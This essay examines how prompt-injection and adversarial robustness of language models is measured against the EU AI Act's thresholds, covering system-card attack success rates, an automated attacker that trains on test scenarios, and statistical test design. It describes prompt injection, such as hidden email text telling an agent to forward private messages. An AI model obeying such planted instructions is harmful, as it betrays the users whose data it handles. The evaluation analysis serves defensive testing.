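Robustness certificates for language models cover fragile adversarial suffixes and changes of a few tokens, so regulators and developers have to judge robustness to most other attacks from test results. They can use a threshold to decide whether a result is acceptable. In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to set their thresholds before testing, but the law lets them choose the values.

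### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must manage the risks of these systems throughout their life and test them before putting them on the market. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. Providers must also reduce the risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable".

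Article 9 contains no number for either requirement and doesn't specify who judges the remaining risk. A provider could choose a limit of 10% for one system and 0.1% for another, as long as each limit suits the system's purpose and the provider sets it before testing. Providers must also estimate the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which for many systems will include deliberate attacks.

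Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its outputs. It sets no numerical threshold for an appropriate level. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against adversarial examples, poisoned training data and attacks that extract confidential information. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness the provider tested, so customers will see the claimed level.

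The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The two bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, which was one reason for the postponement.

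ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, doesn't create this presumption by itself. Its first part (2021) surveys assessment methods, and its second (2023) covers formal methods, which include verifiers such as α,β-CROWN. Both parts explain how to assess robustness, but the user must decide how much is enough.

### Does PROSAC meet the Act's requirements?

Liu and colleagues describe PROSAC, their statistical test of an attack's success rate, as "suitable to satisfy the requirements of the AI Act". They worked from a draft of the Act in which the passage on thresholds was in Article 9(7) and contained the phrase "preliminarily defined". The passage is now in Article 9(8), and its new wording doesn't affect their argument. In the AIhub interview, Feng calls PROSAC's guarantee a "game-changer" for meeting such rules.

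PROSAC has the form that Article 9(8) requires, because evaluators choose a metric, a risk threshold α and an error level ζ before they see any results. But Liu and colleagues' values of 10% for α and 5% for ζ come from experiments on ImageNet photographs that were not tied to any intended purpose. A provider would have to justify its own values for each hazard. In a car, mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is far more dangerous than confusing two similar speed limits, yet PROSAC counts each as one error. The provider could run a separate test for each kind of error, with a lower α for the dangerous ones.

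A bigger obstacle is that a pass covers only the attack the evaluators ran, while foreseeable misuse includes attackers who use other methods or restart the same one. Article 15 also covers poisoned training data and theft of confidential information, which PROSAC doesn't test. A pass could be useful evidence in a provider's file, but it can't satisfy the Act's requirements on its own.

Liu and colleagues also argue that using such a test would help a provider show that it acted with due care, and so limit its liability for negligence. This is more plausible, because for this purpose the test only has to be a sensible precaution. The test would help more if the provider also disclosed which attacks it had left out.

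### Prompt injection by number of attempts

General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT fall under a separate part of the Act. Their developers publish test results in reports called system cards, which often include success rates for prompt injection attacks. The attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read during a task. For example, an email might contain invisible text telling the agent to forward the user's private messages, and the agent might obey when asked to summarize the inbox.

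Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, is unusually detailed. Its first test uses a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The security company Gray Swan built it with AI developers and two official testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks come from public competitions, and Gray Swan selected ones that worked on several models. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

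| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 12 times as high with 15 attempts as with one. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust, with a success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

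Anthropic gives no confidence intervals for these rates, but it does report five successes in 7,124 runs for Fable 5.1. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for one attempt would be about 0.02% to 0.16%. The rates for 10 and 15 attempts are almost exactly 10 and 15 times the single-attempt rate, so they seem to add no information. For 15 attempts, the interval would be about 0.3% to 2.4%, which is too wide to show whether the true rate is below 1%. The correct interval is even wider, because runs on the same 37 scenarios aren't independent.

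Attacks on older models needed fewer attempts to succeed. In a November 2025 test of Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported that attacks on an Opus 4.6 agent operating a computer's graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt. Within 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

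### Attackers that practise on the test

Anthropic warns that a fixed list of old attacks can make a model look safer than it is, so it also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its interactions with models. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new ones, so Shade had not adapted to Fable 5.1 itself. The attacks in the browser test had been developed against Opus 4.7.

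In the results for Fable 5.1 below, the safeguards are programs that scan for hidden instructions in what the agent reads. In the browser, a second program blocks dangerous actions.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
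| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The stronger attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on, compared with 2.68% for the weaker attacker. The model and the 40 scenarios were the same both times, so the entire difference came from the attacker.

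Whether a system meets a given threshold also depends on what the evaluators count. In the computer-use test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 0.07%, which is far below a 10% limit. But those two attempts succeeded in different scenarios, so the success rate by scenario was two of 14, or 14%, which is above the limit. With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the rate by scenario runs from about 2% to 43%.

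The browser result of 0% also needs an interval. An attack that fails once in an environment will often fail there again, so it is safer to count environments than to treat all 1,100 attempts as independent, which would put the upper limit at about 0.3%. Zero broken environments out of 110 are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7% for ten attempts, and this limit holds only if the 110 resemble the ones the agent will meet in use.

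Some of these rates describe a different model from the one named. A safety classifier sends requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Customers use the whole system, so the combined rate is the relevant one for them. The 369 failed attacks don't show how well Fable 5.1 would resist attacks without the classifier, which had already diverted the most suspicious requests.

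Anthropic says the difference between two and five successes in 2,800 attempts can't be distinguished from noise. But it gives no uncertainty intervals for its prompt-injection results and no threshold beyond which a result would be unacceptable.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reports robustness, the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect attacks, which reach the model through outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-5.6 between attacks in the chat and attacks through tools.

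A robustness of 97.13% means that 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded. If that is the rate for a single attempt, the success rate within ten attempts is between 2.87% and 25%, according to the assumption-free bounds on ASR@N. The 2.87% can't be compared with Fable 5.1's 0.1% because the attacks and scenarios differ.

OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons with an earlier model measure progress, but showing that either model is robust enough for a particular use requires a limit.

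### A test with 299 trials

Suppose a developer wants to show that an attack succeeds on fewer than 1% of requests. In the simplest test, the model passes only if the attack fails in every one of n independent trials. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% passes with probability

0.99^n

This first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 trials without a success support a rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

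A trial is one newly drawn request with all the attempts the attacker is allowed. Repeated runs on the same request don't count as extra trials. If the claim is about 15 attempts, the test needs 299 requests and 4,485 attempts. Anthropic's 14 computer-use scenarios could not have supported a claim that the success rate was below 10%, because even zero successes in 14 would leave true rates of up to 19% possible.

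A test with no allowance for successes is hard on good models. If the true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, the model still fails 26% of the time. Allowing a few successes makes the test fairer but requires more trials:

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of failing at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of failing at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% | 68% |
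| 2 | 628 | 3% | 61% |
| 3 | 773 | 1% | 54% |

All four versions limit false passes to 5%. The extra trials mainly protect the developer from false failures, so the developer has a reason to pay for them. A developer who expects a true rate of about 0.5% needs a much larger test than any of the four.

### What to fix before the test

The 5% limit holds only if nobody can adjust the test after seeing results. A written plan for the example could have these steps:

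1. The developer freezes the complete system, including safeguards, fallback models and settings.
2. The evaluators record the claim, the attack and its computing budget, the number of attempts per request, and the rule for judging success.
3. They also record the number of trials, the number of successes allowed, and how to treat runs that crash or return no answer.
4. Someone independent of the developer then draws the requests and the seeds.
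5. The evaluators run every planned trial once and publish the result, whether or not the system passes.

Settings belong in the plan because they can change unnoticed. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used the reasoning mode because a default had changed.

The attack has to be fixed in advance because the choice of attack can decide the result, and a developer who could choose afterwards would choose the weaker one. Against Claude Sonnet 5 in its reasoning mode, the first Shade attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and the stronger one in 19.47%. In a test of 299 independent attempts that allows no successes, Sonnet 5 would pass about 41% of the time against the first attacker and practically never against the second.

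A developer can gain a similar but smaller advantage by choosing which seed to report. If it runs the attack with five seeds and publishes only the result with the fewest successes, the figure will be low partly by chance. The developer can also benefit from choosing the number of attempts, since a model that exceeds the limit at 15 attempts may be well below it at one.

### Retesting until the model passes

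Suppose the true success rate is just above the limit, so that the model passes a test at the 5% level about 5% of the time. With five independent tries, the chance of passing at least once is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

If the developer publishes only the pass, readers will see what looks like a proper test with a 5% error level, although the real chance of a false pass was more than 20%.

The evaluators can prevent this by agreeing on the number of tries beforehand and dividing the 5% error level among them. With five tries at 1% each, each try needs 459 trials without a success. If the evaluators don't know how many tries there will be, they can use Voráček's shrinking error levels for repeated checks, which keep the total at 5%. The first three tries then need 368, 477 and 546 trials without a success.

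Changing the model between tries doesn't remove the problem. If five successive versions all remain just above the limit, the chance that at least one passes the test is still about 23%. A new version also needs to be tested on new requests. If the developer has trained it to refuse the requests that succeeded last time, repeating them shows only that those requests no longer work.

Extending a test after a bad result has the same effect as repeating it. An evaluator might plan 299 trials, see one success, and continue to 473 because the table allows one success there. They might then extend to 628 after a second success and to 773 after a third. Each row is valid if the evaluator chose it in advance, but with this approach a model with a true rate of exactly 1% passes at one of the four stopping points about 11% of the time.

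### The attacker outside the test

Even a perfectly run test measures robustness only to the attack specified in the test plan. A real attacker can read the published report, see which attack failed and build a different one.

Anthropic argues that its Shade tests are harsher than real conditions in two respects. Shade practises on the exact scenarios in the test, while real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack. Shade also gets up to 200 attempts per scenario, while repeated attempts in a real attack raise the chance of detection.

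The second point is weaker for attacks that reach many users at once. In Anthropic's own example, an attacker sends the same email to a thousand inboxes, and each user's agent sees only one attempt. If each agent independently obeyed with a probability of 0.07%, the rate in the Gray Swan benchmark, the attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success. But the agents are copies of the same model, so most emails would probably fail in every inbox and a rare one would succeed in many.

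### For and against a fixed limit

A limit set in advance makes it clear what a result means and who has to act on it. Scores on the biology tests in Anthropic's November system card rose again, and Anthropic decided that they were still below the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher score would have crossed the threshold.

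A stated threshold doesn't help much if the developer can reinterpret the result. The September card reports Anthropic's test of whether a version of the model with reduced safety training could run online influence campaigns. The model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, within the range Anthropic associates with the higher of its two risk tiers. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum and the targets were simulated users rather than people. Both are fair reasons for doubt, but Anthropic knew before the test that the targets were simulated, so it could have decided then what a high score would mean.

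Critics can argue that fixed limits imply false precision. In the 299-trial test, a model with a true rate of 0.9% passes 6.7% of the time and one with 1.1% passes 3.7% of the time. Only the first meets the requirement, but the test hardly distinguishes them. A single rate also doesn't reflect severity. Anthropic checked by hand that all the successful browser attacks were in low-severity scenarios, which matters to users but doesn't change the 2.64% rate. Separate limits for minor and serious harms would account for severity, but each would need its own set of trials.

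Tuning is harder to prevent, because once developers know the test and the pass mark, they can train their models on similar attacks until they pass, even if the models remain vulnerable to other attacks. Tests can also become too easy without deliberate tuning. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses.

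These arguments are stronger against keeping the same attack than against having a limit. Evaluators could keep the limit and the error level constant, replace the attack on a published schedule, and keep the new requests secret until the developer has frozen the model. A pass would then expire when the attack it was based on is replaced. Older results would no longer be comparable with new ones, so evaluators would also have to run the new attack on older models. Anthropic did this with the stronger Shade attacker, which it will use as its main coding test from now on.
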